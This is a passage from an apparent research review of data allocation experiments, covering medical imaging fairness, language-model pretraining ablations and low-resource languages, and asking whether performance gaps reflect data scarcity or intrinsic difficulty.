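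On the three real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table gives some of them in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each pair. One version of the experiment fine-tuned the whole model, and the other fine-tuned only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction.

| Data | How the groups differ | Whole model | Last layer only |
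|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Patient's sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient's sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The true slope for the random split should be zero, so a slope of about one point for skin lesions could easily be due to chance. The slopes for sex and race in chest X-rays are smaller than that, but the X-ray dataset is larger and its own random split had a slope of zero.

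Whether a group needs its own data also depends on which parts of the model are trained. Comments that mention sexual orientation appear to need none of their own data when only the last layer is trained, but when the whole model is trained, accuracy on this grouping depends heavily on how the training set is divided between groups.

Alloula and colleagues then tested three common assumptions about which groups benefit from a larger share: those that were rare in the first round of training, those on which the model did badly afterwards, and those with very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. None of these assumptions held in all three real datasets. For example, X-rays showing support devices made up roughly a fifth of the X-ray data, but fine-tuning on more of them hardly reduced the model's loss.

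Rarity had no significant correlation with sensitivity in any of the three datasets. Poor initial performance was a better predictor. Its correlation with sensitivity was significant for comments (0.93) and X-rays (0.52), and the signs suggest that the groups with the lowest initial accuracy gained the most, as most people would expect. For skin lesions the correlation was only 0.06, but with ten groups it would have had to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The evidence therefore shows that poor initial performance is an unreliable guide to which groups will benefit, but not that it is no guide at all.

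### An explanation from the model's internal representation

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own data when the model represents it differently from the other group. An input's representation is the list of numbers the model turns it into before the last layer. If X-rays of men and women with the same disease have similar representations, a rule that works for men should also work for women.

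In the digit images, the model had to classify digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, so the model could treat red and green digits alike, but it couldn't learn that 7 is odd from seeing only digits below 5. As predicted, accuracy on high or low digits dropped sharply when their share fell, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed. The groups in both pairs had the same initial accuracy, size and proportion of odd digits, so none of the three common assumptions would have predicted this difference.

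They measured separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Across the real datasets, groups with a larger distance were more sensitive to allocation, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when they fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch.

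They also prove an upper limit on sensitivity under these assumptions:

- The task has two possible labels.
- Two models share the same fixed representation, and only their last layers differ.
- Their training sets differ only in allocation.
- The test population is the same for both.
- Among cases with the same true label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε.

The models' accuracies on either group can then differ by at most

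2ε + (difference in the models' overall accuracy)

The proof is short. If the two groups' representations are within ε of each other, each is also within ε of the two groups combined. A model's accuracy on one group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy. Comparing two models uses this step twice, which gives 2ε, and any difference in their overall accuracy comes on top. If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, changing the allocation can change a group's accuracy by at most 11 points. (Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.)

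The theorem's reasoning also implies that one model's accuracies on the two groups can differ by at most ε. When separation is low enough to guarantee a flat curve, the gap between the groups must therefore be small too. So the theorem can't explain why one group does much worse than another at every allocation, which is the case where scarcity and difficulty are hardest to tell apart.

It also gives only an upper limit, so two groups could be far apart and still not need their own data. The distance is also hard to estimate. For skin lesions, even random halves of the data had an estimated distance above 0.25, which made the limit more than 50 points, too high to be of much use. The researchers compared the representations one number at a time and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the average can underestimate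 the distance, and the limit may then not hold.

A correlation between separation and sensitivity doesn't show that one causes the other. To test for a causal link, Alloula and colleagues trained X-ray models with a penalty for representing the groups differently. The penalty reduced the measured distance by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 1 percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed information the model needed, in which case the slope could have fallen because the model was worse at using any data. The original slope was also small, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

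The measure may still be useful for deciding what data to collect. In two models trained on more than a million medical images, X-ray view and scanner type separated the images more than age, ethnicity or sex did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner type raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

### What a flat curve rules out

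If a group's error stays the same at every allocation tested, a shortage of that group's data can't explain the error, at least within that range and at that stage of training. Intrinsic difficulty is one possible explanation, but there are several others.

The group's data may have had its effect earlier in training. In the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, a model fine-tuned without data from women had already been trained on such data in its first round. When they trained models from scratch instead, the slopes for loss were about ten times as steep as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. Similarly, a flat curve from fine-tuning a language model would be weak evidence of whether it had enough Telugu text in pretraining.

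The range of shares tested matters because the first examples from a group often help the most. Per percentage point, performance changed about twice as fast between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100% as it did over the whole range. An experiment that compared only 25%, 50% and 75% could show no change in performance even if a model trained without any examples from the group did much worse.

Data may also be scarce for everyone, as in the invented example above. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with real data. The researchers trained models on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men with similar ages. Accuracy was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. Under-representation can't explain the gap because the sexes had equal shares, and tests of disease severity showed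 at most weak differences between them. Men's brain regions varied more in how strongly they influenced the models' decisions, so men may be harder to classify.

But each balanced dataset had only 126 people with Alzheimer's disease, and accuracy dropped a lot when the researchers halved the data. More data would therefore probably improve the model, and might help men more than women. The study measures the gap between men and women when the model has equally little data on each, and the gap that would remain with unlimited data could be much smaller. The study also averages 50 training runs on overlapping selections of 432 people from the same 573, so the gap is less certain than its small p-value suggests.

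### Is the chest X-ray gap due to anatomy?

When rebalancing doesn't close a gap, researchers can test specific explanations for it. For chest X-rays, one candidate was breast tissue, which can cast a shadow over the lower lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) discusses breast tissue as a difficulty for radiologists as well as models, but also notes experimental evidence against it as the cause of the models' gaps.

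That evidence comes from Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert, in which some patients had more than 80 X-rays and others had one. To stop a few patients from dominating, they kept one X-ray per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if any did. They trained models on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, using ten random splits of the data, and tested each model on equal numbers of women and men.

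The clearest case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the NIH data, models did better on men at every allocation, even when they had trained only on women, so a shortage of women's X-rays can't explain the gap. In CheXpert, models did better on women instead. If anatomy were the main cause, women should have been at a disadvantage in both datasets.

Weng and colleagues then cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and retrained the models. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained models on one dataset and tested on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH, whichever dataset the models had trained on, so the cause seems to lie in the NIH test images or their labels rather than in what the models had learned.

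Wrong labels are one possible explanation. A program extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and such programs can record "no change from previous" as healthy even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Test performance rose considerably, especially in NIH, when the researchers picked an X-ray labeled as diseased for each patient who had one, instead of picking at random. They interpret this as a sign of label errors. But this choice also means that only patients who never had a positive label count as healthy, which could make healthy and diseased X-rays easier to tell apart even if every label were correct.

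Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, are another possible explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax if the X-ray showed no drain. If men with pneumothorax had drains more often than women with pneumothorax in one dataset, models would do better on men there even without any difference in lung anatomy.

These experiments are strong evidence against breast shadow as the main cause, but they don't rule out every physical difference. Anatomy could put women at a disadvantage in both datasets, while something else in CheXpert outweighs it. Weng and colleagues therefore reject the anatomical explanation only tentatively and leave the dataset-specific cause open.

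### Harder groups may need more than an equal share

Scarcity and difficulty can also interact. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) studied this by simulating healthy and ill men and women and making the task harder for women by controlled amounts. In one simulation, they reversed the training labels of up to half of the women. They also varied the share of women from 0% to 100%, and trained 20 models for each combination of share and reversal rate on each of five splits of the data.

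With no reversed labels, equal shares gave the smallest gap and the highest overall accuracy. As the researchers reversed more of the women's labels, the best training set contained a larger share of women. They combined the models' predictions into ensembles and compared equal shares with a set containing 80% women. Equal shares gave a gap 1.3 points smaller when 25% of women's labels were reversed, but the set with 80% women gave a gap 10.6 points smaller when 40% were reversed.

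More examples help here because the errors are random. If 40% of labels are wrong, a majority vote among the labels of 25 similar women is right about 85% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. Women are harder to learn about in this simulation, and a gap appears even when the groups have equal data, but enough data could remove nearly all of it. If half the labels were wrong, they would carry no information and no amount of data would help.

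In a second simulation, the boundary between healthy and ill lay at a different angle for women than for men. The women's task was harder only because the training method included a penalty that favoured the men's angle. Claucich and colleagues count this as task difficulty, but in this report's terms it is a design effect. A somewhat larger share of women in the training set reduced the gap here too.

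They repeated the experiment on two real datasets, where they called a group harder if models did worse on it with equal shares.

| Dataset | Task | Harder group | Best share of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Is the person blond? | Men | 80% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Is there an opacity in the lungs? | Women | 60% |

In CelebA, training on 80% men reduced the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. In CheXpert, the gap was already small with equal shares. Women were the harder group for this task, but models in Weng and colleagues' experiment did better on women when detecting pneumothorax in the same dataset, so which group is harder depends on the disease.

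Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that the performance gap when both groups have equal shares of the training set is only a rough measure of difficulty. If one group's training images are less varied, the model learns less about that group from the same number of images. The researchers suggest using several experts' labels to find out how often people get each case wrong. A best share of 80% for men doesn't mean that men's images are four times as hard as women's, since the best share depends on the size of the training set and on how much each group's images help the model with the other group.

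### When more data makes a model worse

No term in Rolf and colleagues' equation rises as data grows, so the equation implies that adding data never does harm. One of their own datasets is a counterexample. It contains 16,965 images of skin lesions from several studies, including 7,401 from SONIC, a study in which every lesion is benign. When they left SONIC out of the training set and tested on images from the other studies, AUC rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though little more than half the data remained.

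In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) examined the same problem in intensive care, predicting which patients would die at 12 American hospitals with 1,500 training patients each. They trained a model on each hospital's own patients, then added patients from other hospitals and tested again on the original one. Adding patients from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 for hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 for hospital 420.

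To choose which hospitals to add, they trained a second model to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily it could distinguish the patients, the more the hospitals differed. For hospital 199, they compared three ways of adding training data for a simple statistical model.

| Training data | AUC for hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
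| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |

These differences are small, and most test sets contain only about 20 to 40 deaths, because each has 400 patients and death rates are mostly between 5% and 10%. Similarity between hospitals also predicted performance only weakly. When a model was trained on one hospital and tested on another, the correlation between their difference score and the model's performance was −0.30. The harm also depended on the kind of model. For hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added.

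A swap is harder to interpret when the data it removes was harming the model. Suppose the error on one hospital's patients falls when more of them replace patients from a very different hospital in the training set. The model may have had too few patients from the first hospital, or the second hospital's patients may have been making its predictions worse. Removing the second hospital's patients without adding any would show which explanation is right. If the error falls just as much, the original number of patients from the first hospital was not the problem, and a model that accounts for where each patient came from might be able to use both sets.

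## Removing or adding data in language-model training

Language models cost far more to retrain than image classifiers, so researchers usually change a small part of the training text and test only the ability that the change should affect. The groups they compare are often types of fact or sentence rather than whole languages. For example, a model may do badly on rare facts because its training text seldom mentions them or because the questions about them are harder.

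### How a pretraining ablation works

*Rewriting History* by Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describes a general procedure. The researcher picks test items, such as questions about capital cities, and searches the training text for relevant documents. For the capital of France, these might be all the documents that contain both "France" and "Paris". The researcher then deletes, edits or replaces those documents, retrains the model and compares it with the original on the same items.

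Retraining doesn't have to start from scratch. If the developers saved the model at regular intervals, the researcher can load the version saved just before a batch of text and train it on an altered batch. The effect on the test items is

effect = F(M_t) − F(M_t^int)

Here F is the score, M_t is the model after the original batch and M_t^int is the model after the altered one. This takes much less compute than full retraining, but the saved model may already have learned the fact from earlier text, in which case a small effect would mean only that this batch added little.

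Deleting documents also leaves less text to train on, which can make a model slightly worse at everything. Researchers can put other text in place of the deleted documents, or train a control model with the same amount of random text removed:

effect of the content = (drop after removing chosen text) − (drop after removing random text)

If accuracy falls by 20 points in the first case and 3 in the second, the chosen content accounts for 17 points.

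The weakest step is usually the search for relevant training documents. In case studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing methods for identifying these documents did not fully explain what the models could do.

### Questions about rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

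To test whether the documents caused the difference, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every relevant document they had found in C4, a collection of English web text. They then retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining text. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

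Kandpal and colleagues deleted about 30% of C4 without replacing it, so the new model also trained for 30% fewer steps. They tried to account for this by examining only questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. The rare questions are a poor control because their accuracy had little room to fall. A control with random documents removed would have separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of training less. The causal conclusion is still plausible, since the retrained model was only slightly worse overall, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

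The search was also imprecise. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Much of the deleted text was therefore irrelevant to the questions, and some relevant text probably remained.

Removing documents about common facts is also only an indirect test of why rare facts are hard, because it shows how a model does on common facts without those documents. Finding out how the model would do on rare facts with equal data requires adding text about them until they have as many documents as the common facts.

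Kandpal and colleagues checked whether the rare questions were harder. On another set of questions, people who could see the background text were most accurate when there were few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Models given the right Wikipedia passage showed the same trend as people. The rare questions are therefore not harder to understand. But the people and these models could read the answer instead of recalling it, so the comparison doesn't rule out that rare facts take more repetitions to memorise, for instance because they involve unusual names.

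The number of documents needed also depends on the model. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Collecting more general web text may do little to improve accuracy on rare facts, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Across five training collections, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

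### Text that survives the deletion

Deleting every sentence that contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton" can still leave evidence of the connection between them. A later sentence might say that he died there, and others might mention his colleagues at the university. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much these remaining sentences matter in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English, trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts to find out whether it could use facts it had read only in English.

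| Change to the Persian text | What remains |
|---|---|
| Remove sentences naming both the subject and the answer | Other sentences about the subject |
| Remove every sentence naming the subject | Sentences that refer to the subject without the name |
| Replace those sentences with neutral ones | The subject's name, without the facts |
| Remove random other sentences (control) | Every sentence naming a subject or an answer |

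Oji and colleagues removed sentences from a model's Persian training text. Removing only those that named both a fact's subject and its object did not eliminate the model's knowledge of the facts in Persian. When they removed every sentence naming the subject, most of the facts that the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian, and facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world hardly carried over at all. The subjects of this last group are far rarer in English text, and facts about the most frequent ones carried over moderately well, which suggests that a shortage of English text was part of the problem.

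The result also depended on the wrong answers offered. If only one of a question's five options is an Iranian city, a model can guess an Iranian poet's birthplace from the poet's name. Scores were much lower when the wrong options were other Iranian cities. With easy options, a researcher could wrongly conclude that a model needs no Persian text to answer in Persian.

Experiments that add text provide similar evidence about how models learn facts. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2 7B, an open model, on extra material about a set of facts. Background and prerequisite knowledge helped about as much as the same number of tokens of paraphrases of the facts. Counting only the documents that state a fact can therefore understate how much useful text the model has.

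### A rare construction learned from common ones

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this construction in a collection of about 100 million words, or 0.02% of utterances. They trained small models with and without those examples, repeating other text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

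To get a test item right, a model had to score the correct phrase above all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full text were right about 70% of the time, and models trained without the examples 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so random scores would put it first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%.

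The search might have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in the final hand-checked sample. Misra and Mahowald therefore replaced 300 of the known examples with scrambled versions to see whether so few could teach a model a construction. The scores hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably do not explain the 47%.

They then looked for other text from which the models might have learned the construction. Phrases such as "a few days" combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences such as "five miles is a long way" treat a plural amount as a single thing. Together, these patterns are about 26 times as common as the construction. When the researchers removed them as well, the models gave new examples of the construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had much less effect.

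Having few exact examples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data is scarce. The 23-point drop shows that direct examples still help, but their variety matters as well as their number. Models trained on 1,224 examples with varied adjectives and nouns generally gave higher scores to new examples than models trained on about as many repetitive ones.

Two languages with equally few examples of a construction can differ in how much useful evidence they contain, because one may have more related constructions for a model to learn from.

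### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions were related, but Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for related constructions automatically in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They built on work by Patil and colleagues (2024), who had removed direct examples of 15 English grammar patterns, one pattern at a time, and found that models could still learn them. However, Dai and colleagues note that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalisation.

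Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how much one training sentence affects a test result without retraining the model:

change in test loss if sentence i is removed ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹g_i

N is the number of training sentences, g_i is the gradient of the loss on sentence i (how that loss changes as each parameter changes), and q is the gradient of the test loss. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Removing sentence i shifts the parameters by roughly H⁻¹g_i/N, and multiplying that shift by q gives the change in test loss. The formula is only approximate for neural networks, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

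For each pattern, researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the training text. For every pattern and in all five starting models, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. One pattern involves matching "themselves" or "itself" to the right noun in a complicated sentence. A structurally much simpler sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", helped models learn it.

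For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing the influential indirect sentences did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones. This doesn't show that indirect evidence is more valuable in general, because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. They also didn't check the indirect sentences by hand, so some may be direct examples that the filters missed.

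The largest drops tended to occur for patterns that the models had learned poorly. For a pattern involving the word "only", accuracy was 82% before the removal and fell 42 points more than it did when random text was removed. If removing random text had little effect, the final accuracy was about 40%, whereas a model that had merely lost its evidence should have guessed between the two sentences and scored near 50%. The removal may instead have biased the model towards the wrong wording in the test's sentence templates, a possibility that Dai and colleagues raise for poorly learned patterns.

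### Random starts and small models

Retrained models also differ by chance. On one of the 15 patterns, the accuracy of Dai and colleagues' starting models had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, not much less than the smallest effect they found. They reduced this noise by giving each retrained model the same starting weights and sentence order as the model they compared it with. If removal made no difference, all five comparisons would favour the predicted direction with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With three comparisons, the probability would be 12.5%, so even complete agreement would not reach the usual 5% level on this test.

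Training five models for each condition is practical only if the models are small. Retraining Dai and colleagues' 270 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each had only 67 million parameters. They cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways, but also evidence that the text that most influences large models shares fewer words with the test. Larger models can also learn more from the same documents, as Kandpal and colleagues found with BLOOM. A large drop in a small model's performance is therefore weak evidence of how far a much larger model's performance would drop.

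### Adding text from other languages

For a whole language, researchers can vary the total amount of text without searching for relevant documents. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models covering 252 languages. They first trained models on one language each, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where that much text existed. They then kept the target language's text the same and added up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. Each target language kept its own tokeniser, built from 10,000 lines of text, so the results don't reflect tokenisers improving with more data.

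They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would have produced the same score in a model trained on that language alone. To do this, they fitted a learning curve for each language:

score = c − a·x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens. Many low-resource languages had too few points to fit all three constants, so Chang and colleagues used the median value of a from better-resourced languages. The estimates for low-resource languages therefore depend partly on the assumption that their learning curves resemble those of better-resourced languages, which a study of intrinsic difficulty would need to test.

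For languages with 1 million tokens, adding text from other languages helped a little. In the best case, 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as 33% more target-language text, which is about 330,000 tokens, or one for every 300 added. Dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more. A language with 1 billion tokens has 1,000 times as much text, so an increase of a third leaves nearly all the difference in data.

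For languages that already had 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages made predictions worse. The effect was like losing 63% of the target-language text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Scarcity doesn't explain this decline, because none of that text was actually removed. The harm was smaller in larger models, so the likely cause is limited capacity, which is a result of model design.

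The largest of these models had only 45 million parameters, and limited capacity should matter less in models hundreds of times larger. Chang and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, so the amount of data in one language needed to replace data in another could differ for tasks such as answering questions.

### Adding Chichewa and Māori text to a pretrained model

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models and two languages with little text, Chichewa (spoken in Malawi) and Māori. They continued pretraining Gemma 3, Google's open model, on several mixtures of text. The table shows the results for Chichewa with the 4-billion-parameter version. The last column is the share of the original gap between Chichewa (39.95) and English (65.17) that each mixture closed.

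| Text added | Chichewa average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.95 | – |
| Chichewa web text | 48.77 | 35% |
| Chichewa web text, rewritten by a language model | 49.44 | 38% |
| Rewritten Chichewa text and English educational text | 49.60 | 38% |
| The same, plus English educational text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 | 47% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because the Chichewa average includes translation tests, which have no English-only equivalent. Leaving those tests out changes the final figure only slightly, to 46%.

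Ordinary Chichewa web text produced most of the gain, which is good evidence that Chichewa data had been scarce. The later steps changed the content of the text as well as the amount. Rewriting removed errors and expanded the text, and the translated pages added educational material that Chichewa websites may lack. That material seems to have helped mainly because it was in Chichewa, since adding educational text in English had raised the score by only 0.16 points.

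Some of the improvement may be specific to machine-translated tests. The final model gained an average of 12.2 points on the nine tests that Zamir and colleagues had machine-translated, but 4.5 and 7.2 points on the two comparable tests with human translations. Training on machine-translated text may have made the model better at machine-translated questions, although the tests also differ in subject.

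The 47% does not mean that the remaining 53% is intrinsic difficulty, because Chichewa still had very little text compared with English. The whole training mixture had about 433 million tokens, a third of them English. Model size mattered almost as much as the added data. In Chichewa, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 50.68 without the added text, while the smaller model scored 51.82 with it. In Māori, the added text raised the smaller model's score from 36.07 to 47.72, while the larger model scored 44.88 without it. The larger Gemma may also have been trained on more text originally, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

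### Pretraining or later training

Even if more text closes a gap, developers need to know which stage of training lacked data. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) measured the effects of two stages in turn, first continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Macedonian text and then training it on example instructions in Macedonian. The extra pretraining helped most on tests of factual recall and made no significant difference on tests of reading comprehension. The instructions added about 2 points on average. This suggests that Llama mainly lacked factual knowledge it could use in Macedonian. But the original model had already learned to follow instructions, so the 2-point gain understates how much instruction examples would help a model that had never seen any.

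Researchers can sometimes tell what a model is missing without retraining it. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, has too little text for the approach that Zamir and colleagues used for Chichewa. They translated Inuktitut questions into English before giving them to GPT-4o, and its accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The model must have had the knowledge to answer many of those questions but not enough command of Inuktitut to use it, so more facts alone would not have fixed the problem.

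The effect of data at one stage can also depend on the other stage. Training all four combinations shows whether it does, as in these invented scores:

| | No later-stage examples in the language | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 40 | 42 |
| More pretraining text in the language | 44 | 60 |

The later-stage examples add 2 points to the original model's score and 16 to the score of the model with more pretraining. The original model had not learned the language well enough to benefit from them. A researcher who tested only that model would wrongly conclude that the examples were nearly useless.

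The same comparison applies to safety. Developers mostly use later training to teach models to decline harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and much of that training is in English. A model might behave less safely in Chichewa because it saw few safety examples in the language, or because weak pretraining left it unable to understand the request. If adding Chichewa safety examples improves the original model, it had too few of them. If they help only after more pretraining in Chichewa, weak pretraining was limiting the model.

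Zamir and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the later stage matters, although they tested safety only in English. They built their Chichewa model from the version of Gemma that had not gone through Google's later training. They then trained it on instruction examples, but did not put it through Google's full process. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter models on two tests where higher scores are better.

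| Model | ToxiGen (toxic language) | BBQ (social bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 with Google's later training | 81.49 | 59.34 |
| Chichewa model | 42.45 | 48.66 |
| Merged model | 77.55 | 54.25 |

The merged model combines the parameters of the other two:

merged = base + 0.4 · (Google's finished model − base) + 0.6 · (Chichewa model − base)

Merging recovered most of the loss on ToxiGen and about half of it on BBQ without further training. The base model's English pretraining was the same throughout, so weak English pretraining can't explain the Chichewa model's low scores. The likely causes are the missing later training and changes from adapting the model to Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging alone will make models safe in every language, and they recommend building safety datasets with speakers of low-resource languages.

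## Comparing real languages at equal amounts of data

Researchers can limit every language to the same amount of text instead of adding text to a low-resource language. They then train a separate model on each language, so that the languages don't share one model's capacity, and treat the remaining gap as the equal-data gap at that amount. But researchers disagree about what counts as the same amount of text and how to compare scores across languages, which is partly why they have reached opposite conclusions about whether some languages are harder than others.

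### What counts as the same amount of text

Suppose the same 1,000 sentences exist in English and in an invented language, X, which has its own script.

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Bytes | 130,000 | 390,000 |

If both models train on 130,000 bytes, the training data for X contains only a third of the sentences, compared with five sixths if both train on 25,000 tokens. Matching the number of sentences works for translations, but in ordinary web text one language's sentences may be much longer than another's.

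Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, propose matching the amount of content. They use parallel text to calculate each language's byte premium:

byte premium = (bytes needed in the language) / (bytes needed for the same content in English)

Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10, so matching 5 MB of English takes 25.5 MB of Burmese. Georgian has a byte premium of 4.34, so 1 GB of Georgian has about as much content as 230 MB of English. Reporting the size of training data in bytes can therefore make Georgian look much better supplied than it is.

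The byte premium has two main components:

byte premium ≈ (bytes per character) × (characters needed, relative to English)

UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores an unaccented Latin letter in one byte and a character from any other script in two or more. A Mandarin character takes more bytes than an English letter, but a Mandarin text needs fewer characters than the same text in English. If a script used three bytes per character and needed 40% as many characters as English, its byte premium would be only 1.2. The number of bytes per character is an arbitrary result of the encoding, but the number of characters depends partly on the language's words and grammar.

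Byte premiums are fairly stable. Arnett and colleagues calculated them from three large parallel collections, including the Bible, and the three sets of values correlated above 0.9 with each other. Even 100 lines per language pair gave similar results. When they adjusted training-data figures for byte premiums, the figures predicted multilingual models' test scores better, but the improvement was not significant (p = 0.13).

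Even when training texts have the same content, the number of examples of each word form differs between languages. An English noun has two forms, singular and plural, while a Turkish noun has at least 12. If a text mentions books 120 times and uses the forms equally often, each form appears 60 times in English and at most 10 times in Turkish. A Turkish model may therefore need more text to learn all the forms, even if it could eventually predict Turkish as well as an English model predicts English.

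### Scoring by bits per English character

Perplexity per token can't fairly rank models with different tokenisers. Averaging over characters avoids that problem but makes the result depend on spelling. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, give the example of the Czech word "puč" and its German equivalent "Putsch". If a model gives each word a probability of 1 in 64, each takes 6 bits to encode. That is 2 bits per character for the Czech word and 1 for the German, because German spells the same sound with more letters.

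Their solution is to test every model on translations of the same sentences and divide by the length of the English version:

bits per English character = (total bits for the sentence) / (characters in its English version)

If a model uses 60 bits to encode a sentence whose English version has 50 characters, the score is 1.2 bits per English character, whatever the language's spelling or tokeniser. The choice of English is arbitrary, since another reference language would multiply every score by the same constant.

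The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Cotterell and colleagues' results, the model needed 0.78 bits per character for French and 0.85 for English, so French was easier by that measure. But the French translations were longer. Dividing their total bits by the number of characters in the English text gives 0.92, so the model needed more bits to predict the same content in French.

### Is complex inflection harder to predict?

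Cotterell and colleagues used this measure to test whether languages with more inflection, such as endings for case, number and tense, are harder to predict. They trained models on translations of the same European Parliament speeches in 21 languages, so every language had equal content. Their main model was a neural network that predicted one character at a time. They counted the grammatical categories that each language's word forms distinguish, and also trained models on text with every word replaced by its dictionary form. The table shows some of the results.

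| Language | Inflectional categories | Bits per English character, original text | Bits per English character, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Swedish | 35 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Slovenian | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across the 21 languages, the rank correlation between the number of inflectional categories and the bits needed to encode the text was 0.59. When words were replaced with their dictionary forms, the correlation was −0.13, which was not significant, and Finnish went from much harder than English to slightly easier. Inflection can't be the whole explanation, because German was harder than Slovenian even though German has far fewer inflectional categories.

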